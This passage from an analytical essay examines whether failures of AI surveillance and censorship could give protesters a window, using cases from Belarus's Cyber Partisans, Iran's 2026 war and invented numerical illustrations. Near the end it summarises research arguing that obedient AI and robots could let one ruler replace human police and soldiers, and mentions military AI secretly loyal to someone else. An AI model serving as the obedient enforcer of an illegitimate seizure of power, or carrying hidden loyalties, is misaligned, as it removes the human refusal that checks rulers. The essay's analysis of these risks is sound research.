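Monitors abroad could detect some failures of censorship in a similar way. Aceto and colleagues note that Iran's filters act on traffic in both directions, so researchers can test them from outside the country. The Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto has tested the Chinese messaging app WeChat by sending messages between its own accounts and checking which ones arrive. Someone who repeated such a test every few minutes could detect a failure almost as soon as it began. They would then have to get the news to people inside the country, many of whom cannot open foreign websites.

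Outsiders have nothing comparable to measure for a police face-matching system, which can run on a closed network that never exchanges data with a computer abroad. If the system ran on a commercial cloud, outsiders could see a failure of the whole cloud, but not a fault in the police software alone.

### What could reveal a failure of surveillance

The staff who run the system are the most likely to know of a failure, and some of them might talk. Suppose each has a 1 percent chance of telling an outsider on the first day. If 20 people in one police bureau know, the chance that at least one talks is about 18 percent. If 500 people in fifty bureaus know, it is over 99 percent. A widespread failure would therefore be hard to keep secret, even if the staff were very loyal. But if an engineer tells only her brother, most of the city still won't know, and he may have good reason not to say where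 he heard it.

Missed arrests can also suggest that monitoring has stopped, but people notice them more slowly. If police normally catch fugitives within minutes of a camera match, as they once did in Hangzhou, a wanted man who walks past cameras all afternoon without being arrested has reason to suspect an outage. He cannot be sure, because officers may be following him to see whom he meets. Other people would not know that he had avoided arrest unless he told them.

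People can see a surveillance system fail when it displays its results in public. In 2018, a screen in Ningbo, China, that displayed the faces of jaywalkers wrongly showed the businesswoman Dong Mingzhu, because a camera had recognized her face in an advertisement on a passing bus. If officers at a checkpoint put away their scanners and began copying identity card numbers by hand, everyone in line would see it, but they would not know whether the fault affected one scanner or the whole city.

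Attackers who had disabled a system could announce it, as hackers in Belarus and Iran have done after attacking their governments' computers. An announcement can reach far more people in an hour than a rumor from an engineer. But attackers have a reason to exaggerate, so they would need to prove their claim. They might publish the system's internal error messages or take over the screens in a main square. Even that would show only that they had got into part of the system, since the computers that run the screens may not be connected to those that match faces.

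### Reasons to distrust the news

Reports of an outage might be false. In Copenhagen, the disappearance of the police led to rumors that many women were being attacked at night. Trolle's office asked the hospitals for weekly figures on admissions after rape, and there were hardly any. Residents of a dictatorship would have no similar way to check a rumor that its cameras had stopped working.

A government could also spread news of an outage itself, as a trap to see who responds. Chinese people might think of the spring of 1957, when Mao Zedong encouraged intellectuals to criticize the Communist Party. After a few weeks of open criticism, the party began to punish hundreds of thousands of people. Historians disagree about whether Mao had planned this from the start. People who remember the episode might wait before sharing a post, even if it hasn't been deleted.

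People who hear a true report that monitoring has failed in one district may still not know whether it has failed in their own, especially if the two districts use different systems.

A report that the cameras are down may also be out of date by the time people hear it. In an example with invented numbers, ten people know of a failure when it begins, and the number doubles every hour. Engineers repair the system after 7 hours, when 1,280 people know. If the rumor keeps spreading at the same rate for another 7 hours, about 164,000 people will have heard it, more than 99 percent of them after the repair.

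These doubts compound. Suppose a woman thinks there is an 80 percent chance that a report is true and, if it is, an 80 percent chance that it is not a trap, with the same chance that it applies to her city and the same chance that it is still current. She should then put the chance that she can safely rely on it at only about 41 percent. People already in a crowd can settle some of these doubts by watching how the police behave, but they cannot see whether the software that might identify them next week is working.

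### Notice time for visible, announced and hidden failures

The cases below give a rough idea of how soon people respond to each kind of lapse. The times run from the start of the lapse, except for Clubhouse, where they run from when users began rushing to join.

| Case | How people could learn of it | Earliest clear response | Later course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romania, 1989 | Live television | Crowds the same afternoon | Ruler fled after about 24 hours |
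| Montreal, 1969 | Public strike | Bank robbery within about 3 hours | Crowd of hundreds after about 10 hours |
| Denmark, 1944 | Radio announcement | More burglaries within days | Robbery still rising after 2 months |
| Clubhouse, 2021 | Word of mouth and open use | Thousands of users within days | Blocked after about a week |
| Kansas City, 1972–73 | Missing patrol cars | None in the surveys | None after a year |

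If a failure is announced and people trust the source, they could notice it within a few minutes to a few hours. The Danish robberies suggest that some people would wait much longer for proof. A failure of censorship might become widely known within hours during unrest but take a day or more in a quiet week. Both ranges are guesses, because none of these cases involved a failure of AI.

A hidden failure of face matching or threat scoring could go unnoticed by the public indefinitely. Staff might leak the news within a day, or engineers might finish the repair before anyone outside heard of it, in which case even a long failure would create no window for protest.

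If one fault stopped both censorship and face matching, people might notice that banned posts were staying up and suspect within hours that face matching had stopped too. But they might suspect this just as quickly if only the censorship had failed, and go out into the streets while the police could still identify them.

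## Attempts to disable a regime's police and surveillance in Belarus and Iran

In Belarus and Iran, the government's enemies tried to weaken its hold on the population, partly in the hope that people would rise up. Neither attempt has produced an uprising so far.

### Belarus and the plan for a "Moment X"

In August 2020, Alexander Lukashenko, president of Belarus since 1994, claimed victory in an election that his opponents and many foreign governments called fraudulent. Well over 100,000 people marched through Minsk on several Sundays, and workers at some large state factories walked out. The exiled opposition leader Sviatlana Tsikhanouskaya gave Lukashenko until October 25 to resign and called a national strike for the next day. The date was widely known, and students and some private businesses joined, but the big state plants kept running. The security apparatus was still fully working,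 and the police kept making arrests.

The Cyber Partisans, a group of computer specialists, told the opposition news site Charter 97 that they had formed after the police violence of August 9–11. *Belarusian cyber-guerillas have a victory plan for the revolution* (Euromaidan Press, 2021) describes the "Victory Plan" they published on April 12, 2021. The plan centered on Moment X, the start of an open-ended mass protest. The hackers would disrupt state systems that day, while an allied resistance group carried out its own operations and self-defense squads protected the crowds.

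The plan was meant to make the protest and the disruption coincide. If the systems failed on a quiet day, the state could repair them before anyone gathered. Attackers who choose when the systems fail can cut notice time to almost nothing, or even let the crowd form first. If a crowd needs eight hours to grow too large to contain, and the attackers wait six hours before they act, the systems have to stay down for only two. But the police can use everything they have during the first six hours, when the crowd is smallest.

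This works only if people know beforehand when to come. The simplest way is to agree on a date, which is how large crowds formed on time in Egypt and Iran after the networks went down. But if hundreds of thousands of people know the date, the police know it too. They can arrest organizers the week before, fill the squares with officers and keep engineers on duty all night.

The Victory Plan therefore set no date. It provided for a "Phase X", a period during which the organizers could call Moment X at any time. They planned to keep the phase's length secret and hoped the authorities would tire of waiting and become less vigilant. People had to agree in advance on how to respond to a signal.

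A signal keeps more of the surprise than a date set in advance, but supporters can still tire of waiting. The signal also needs a channel, and the authorities cut most internet access for about three days after the 2020 election. They could do so again, or send a false signal to see who turned up. A sudden call also doesn't give people time to ask their friends and workmates whether they are going, as a date set weeks ahead would.

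Anastasiia Hatsenko, the information security expert who wrote the article for Euromaidan Press, thought the main danger to the plan was that citizens would not respond, a greater threat than the police unmasking the hackers. Belarusians were tired of beatings and of protests that had changed nothing, and many were leaving the country. She also said that publishing so much of the plan would help the government prepare for it.

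The hackers got into police and passport databases in 2021 and claimed to have at least partly paralyzed whole areas of the state's punitive system, but Moment X did not follow. Lukashenko told officials who could not protect their computers to go back to writing on paper, and the interior ministry denied that the leaks had led to mass resignations.

The group's best-known attack came in late January 2022, when Russia was moving troops into Belarus before invading Ukraine. The Cyber Partisans disabled state railway computers and offered to restore them if the Russian troops left and the government freed certain political prisoners. Gallagher (2022) reports in *Belarus's New Revolutionaries* that trains stopped in several cities and long lines formed for tickets. The government met neither demand. In March, the railway opened 50 extra ticket offices, in effect falling back on clerks while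 it worked on its systems. A former railway employee estimated in the summer that engineers had repaired about 90 percent of the systems. He also said that the hacking, together with physical sabotage by former police officers, had disrupted Russian military transport for a week in March. Gallagher could not verify either claim.

If the estimate is right, some damage from this deliberate attack lasted more than five months. But trains were running long before then, just as South Korea restored its most essential services weeks before the last ones. The attackers meant to extract concessions and hinder an army, so the attack does not show whether Belarusians would have protested if police systems had failed.

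The war in Ukraine then changed the group's priorities. In The Record's *How the Belarusian Cyber Partisans are fighting a digital war*, its spokesperson, Yuliana Shemetovets, admitted that its capacity to bring about a revolution was limited. She said that anyone planning one had to ask whether Russia was too weak to send troops, and that the first step was to help Ukraine win. The group still wanted to preserve its access to state systems for "a critical moment". A year later it was having trouble keeping volunteers, according to *In the digital shadows, Belarusian cyber partisans unnerve Lukashenka* (Kirichenko, 2025).

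Nobody appears to have called Moment X. The Counteroffensive's *Is Russia opening a new front in Belarus?* reports that in 2026 the Cyber Partisans' declared mission was to make Belarus's support for Russia as costly as possible. Lukashenko was still in power, and PISM's *Belarus completes test of its armed forces* describes him negotiating with Washington while pursuing closer integration with Moscow. CEPA, a Washington think tank, has called the group a thorn in his side but not a mortal threat.

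### The strikes on Iran's internal security forces

On February 28, 2026, seven weeks after Iran's security forces crushed the January protests, the United States and Israel began bombing the country. The supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, died on the first day. President Trump told members of the Revolutionary Guards, the military force that protects the regime, to lay down their weapons. He told ordinary Iranians to take over their government once the bombing was finished (Asadzade 2026, *Why the Islamic Republic Still Stands*).

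By mid-March, the conflict monitor ACLED had recorded more than 900 American and Israeli strikes. At least 30 percent of them hit core facilities of Iran's system of domestic control, including sites of the Basij, a volunteer militia under the Revolutionary Guards.

| Target | Strikes by mid-March |
|---|---|
| Police facilities | more than 100 |
| Revolutionary Guards sites with a possible role in domestic security | more than 100 |
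| Basij facilities | more than 70 |
| Sites linked to intelligence agencies | more than 30 |
| Local governorate buildings | at least 12 |

On March 11, Israeli drones began hitting Basij checkpoints in Tehran, Karaj and Shiraz. Drop Site News' *As Israel Calls for an Uprising in Iran* reports that Israel killed the commander of the Basij six days later, and that it had publicly said it wanted the bombing to provoke a revolution or a coup.

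Before the war, the head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence agency, told Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu that his agency could set off a revolt in Iran within days of the first strikes. After three weeks there was no revolt, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Israeli plan to trigger Iranian uprising has failed to materialize* (2026), which summarizes a New York Times report. ACLED figures reported by the Indian outlet Madhyamam show that 99.2 percent of demonstrations during the war supported the government. Only one opposed it, on March 25, and security forces killed 10 people there. Iran was offline, so the count may have missed small protests, but it could hardly have missed crowds like those of January.

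The two sides agreed to a ceasefire in early April, after more than five weeks of fighting. The day with the most strikes, 135, came just before the ceasefire (Raleigh, 2026, *Clionadh Raleigh on ceasefire deal after record number of strikes in Iran*).

The calls to rise up were vague about timing. In his first message, Trump told people to wait. On March 10, Netanyahu said that he would create the right conditions "in the coming days" and that Iranians should be ready. Reza Pahlavi, who in January had named an evening and an hour, now only asked them to stay prepared for a possible call. Much as in Belarus's Phase X, Iranians were told to wait but not for how long.

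### Why Iranians stayed at home

The Iranian security forces lost many buildings but relatively few people. Human rights groups estimated that about 4,000 security personnel had died by mid-March, whereas hundreds of thousands work for the internal security services, according to ACLED. If the total were 400,000, the loss would be 1 percent. Commanders moved men and equipment into schools, mosques and sports complexes, and the lightly bombed eastern and northern provinces still had reserves. Ynet's *Ambitious Mossad plan to spark Iran uprising seems to fall short* cites officials who thought that fear of these forces had prevented mass protest. Trump also came to see the threat of being shot as "a very big hurdle" for people without weapons, according to Hvylya.

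But the forces had been at least as strong in January, when people protested anyway. By March, Iranians had seen those forces kill thousands. The UK government's *Country bulletin Iran* (2026) reports that one human rights agency had counted 42,324 arrests by January 28. Many of the people who might have organized another protest were therefore in prison or in hiding. Kadivar (2026) argues in *Why the Iranian Regime Owns the Streets* that the crackdown shattered the opposition's ability to organize.

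The January killings also made official warnings believable. On March 10, Iran's police chief said that his forces would treat anyone who took to the streets at the enemy's request as an enemy, and that they were ready to shoot. A 21-year-old Basij member at a Tehran checkpoint told Drop Site News that he would immediately shoot anyone who answered the calls to revolt.

The January killings cannot be the only reason that Iranians stay home during a war. Many people abroad also expected an uprising when Israel bombed Iran for 12 days in June 2025, before the killings, but none came, according to The Jerusalem Post.

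In both wars, the bombing itself made gathering dangerous, and residents of Tehran avoided going out unless they had to. But it did not make gathering impossible, since government supporters met in squares every day from the start of the 2026 war. They had police protection and an organization to bring them there, which by Kadivar's count included more than 25,000 mosque centers with over two million members. These crowds were also an obstacle, because an opposition march would have had to take the squares from them.

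Some critics of the government also rallied to it as strikes hit schools and hospitals and Trump suggested that Iran's map might look different after the war. Asadzade quotes a woman whom security forces had beaten at earlier protests. She said she would join a pro-government rally even if the authorities promised to execute her after victory, because an occupied or partitioned country would leave nothing to build a movement on. It is hard to tell how many people felt this way. The Iranian American advocacy group NIAC attributes much of the quiet to nationalism, but warns that the absence of protest does not mean people accept their government.

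These explanations can be partly separated by comparing periods in which different conditions held.

| Period | Bombing | Recent mass killing of protesters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | yes | no | no uprising |
| Early January 2026 | no | not until January 8 | nationwide protest |
| February 28 to early April 2026 | yes | yes | almost no recorded protest |
| April to December 2026 | ceasefire, but no clear peace | yes | labor protests and strikes; government still in power |

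Protest did not become much easier after the ceasefire, which suggests that bombs and patriotism had not been the main obstacles. The authorities announced new arrests almost daily, and by April 23 they had executed at least 13 political prisoners since the start of the war, according to ABC News (2026). In June, hard-liners were confident that they could stop any dissent by force, according to Arab News' *With war likely over, Iranian rulers must face demands* (2026). *After 6 months of war, Iran's battered regime remains entrenched* (Al-Shalchi and Myre, 2026) describes a regime that had dug in and taken a harder line by late August.

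Fear of the surviving forces therefore seems to be the best single explanation for 2026, and the January killings had greatly increased that fear. The comparison is imperfect because the war had no clear end. Al-Shalchi and Myre still described a war in August, and Iran was under a blockade in November. By surviving the bombing, the regime also gave the public evidence of its strength, which discourages further attempts in the model by Angeletos and colleagues.

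The next challenge came in late November, when truck drivers went on strike over high prices, according to The National's *'Twenty cities, one voice'* (2026). By December 1 the strike was in its tenth day and had reached 15 provinces, according to NCRI's *Nationwide Truckers' Strike Continues in Iran and Expands in 15 Provinces* (2026). NCRI is an exile group that wants to overthrow the government, so it has reason to play up unrest. On November 26, the new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, called for a fundamental change in the Basij, according to Bolurchi's *Iran’s Regime Expands Basij Mobilization as Labor Protests Spread* (2026), also written for NCRI.

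Iranian workers usually protest over wages or pensions rather than call for the government's fall, so they meet less violence than protesters who demand it. But districts with more of these workers' protests were more likely to join the uprisings of 2018, 2019 and 2022, according to research cited by MERIP (2026), a publication on Middle Eastern politics. Even a truckers' strike that wins no concessions could leave behind the personal ties that people would need during an outage.

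### What the war implies about an AI outage

The war is an imperfect stand-in for an AI outage, and there is no public record of which Iranian cameras, databases or matching systems stopped working during it. In a peacetime outage, without bombs or a foreign army, people would have less reason to stay indoors or rally to the government. But the outage would also kill no commanders and destroy no police stations, so protesters would face intact human forces rather than the damaged ones Iranians faced in March.

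Mass protest never began during the war, so the war provides no estimate of how long it would have taken to form. But it is evidence against the idea that people will protest as soon as someone damages a regime's police and surveillance. People in Tehran could see ruined police stations, but they could also see armed men searching cars a few streets away. In an AI outage, people would probably also judge the danger by the police they could see, regardless of what they had heard about the software.

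### What human forces can do without AI

The January crackdown suggests that an AI outage would hamper Iran's intelligence ministry most and would hardly affect armed Basij militiamen on the streets. According to CIVICUS Lens' *Iran*, the Revolutionary Guards led the crackdown and the Basij committed much of the street violence, while the ministry coordinated arrests and went after people who had been outspoken online or had joined earlier protests.

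People can also take over some of the surveillance. During Israeli strikes, Tehran residents chanted against the regime from their roofs, and Basij offices sent men and women through the streets to find out which apartment blocks the chants came from, according to *Why Don't the Iranian People Rise Up?*, published by the Middle East Forum, an advocacy group hostile to the government. Such patrols can locate the building but would need an informer inside to identify who was chanting.

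Watching a whole population through informers takes many people. In 1989, East Germany's Stasi had about 91,000 employees and some 189,000 informers, together about 1.7 percent of the country's 16.4 million people. At that rate, China would need about 24 million employees and informers. A government that has relied on software for years could not recruit such a network during an outage, though it could put every officer it has on the streets of the capital.

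A fallback force helps a regime only if it obeys orders. Middle East Forum's *Iran Is Terrified of the ‘Day After’ the War* argues that Tehran could not trust its own men and brought in allied militias. Asadzade found no credible reports of significant defections in the war's first weeks, and ACLED concludes that the system can absorb very high public discontent without the Revolutionary Guards splitting. Both accounts may be right, since Tehran could have prepared for a mutiny that did not happen.

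A regime can also fall back on foreign forces. In August 2020, Vladimir Putin announced that Russia had formed a police reserve to send to Belarus if the unrest got out of control. Protesters might have had to win before those officers arrived, even if Belarus's own police and surveillance systems had stayed down for a month.

Protesters can also try to make officers afraid of being identified. Gallagher reports that the former police officers allied with the Cyber Partisans used 10 million stolen passport and license photographs to build their own facial recognition system. They used it to name officers who had attacked protesters, turning retrospective identification against the police. This fear may lead an officer to hold back if he expects the regime to fall, but an officer who thinks he is already on a list may fight harder to keep it in power.

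### If AI replaced the police

All these governments still depend on large numbers of soldiers, officials and workers. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could end that dependence. Throughout history, people's reluctance to carry out illegal or unethical orders has limited what rulers could do. Sufficiently advanced AI systems and robots could do the same work while obeying one person. Strikes and civil disobedience might then achieve little, because machines would do the strikers' jobs. They are describing AI far more capable than the systems of 2025, including robots that can fully replace human soldiers.

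A ruler who replaced most police and soldiers with machines would not face the refusals that helped protesters elsewhere. Officials in Leipzig canceled the order to act because Berlin was not answering the telephone, and an army unit in Madagascar changed sides. Machines would have done neither, but if they failed, few people would be left to take over.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose two regimes can each contain 100,000 protesters while their AI works. One has kept its police and can contain 60,000 without AI. The other has dismissed most of its police and can contain only 5,000. As in the earlier illustration, 1,000 people come out first, and everyone learns of the AI failure immediately.

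| Regime | Crowd it can contain in an outage | Time to outgrow it, doubling every 12 hours | Doubling every 3 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept its police | 60,000 | about 71 hours | about 18 hours |
| Dismissed most of them | 5,000 | about 28 hours | about 7 hours |

With AI working, the crowd would need about 80 hours at the slower rate. The outage would therefore save protesters only about 9 hours against the regime that kept its police, but 52 against the second regime. A 7-hour outage, far too short in the earlier illustration, would be just long enough against the second regime if the crowd doubled every 3 hours. The protesters would still have to achieve their aim before the AI systems came back, or disable them permanently.

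The second regime might not be so exposed. Robots and drones that carry their own software could keep working when a data center fails. If AI also did the repairs, no engineer could slow them by going on strike. The ruler could also buy from several suppliers, so that one fault would not stop everything. Forethought recommends this to democratic governments as protection against military AI that is secretly loyal to somebody else, but it would protect a dictator against outages equally well. Using several suppliers might be difficult, though. Davidson and his colleagues expect that if one developer's AI were far ahead, it might design most military systems and reuse the same software in them, so that a few flaws could compromise most of them.

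An accidental outage would also rarely coincide with unrest. If a regime had two day-long outages a year at random times, there would be about a 5 percent chance of one beginning during a given ten days of protest. But heavy use during unrest can cause failures, and an attacker can choose the day, as the Cyber Partisans intended to. Such a plan would threaten a ruler without police more than it threatened Lukashenko in 2021.

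The obvious precaution is to keep some police in reserve. They would have to keep training while machines did the policing, because officers dismissed years earlier could not return as a disciplined force within 28 hours, and some might join the crowd. But a reserve large enough to control the capital during an outage would also be large enough to refuse an order, so the ruler would again depend on human cooperation when he needed it most.
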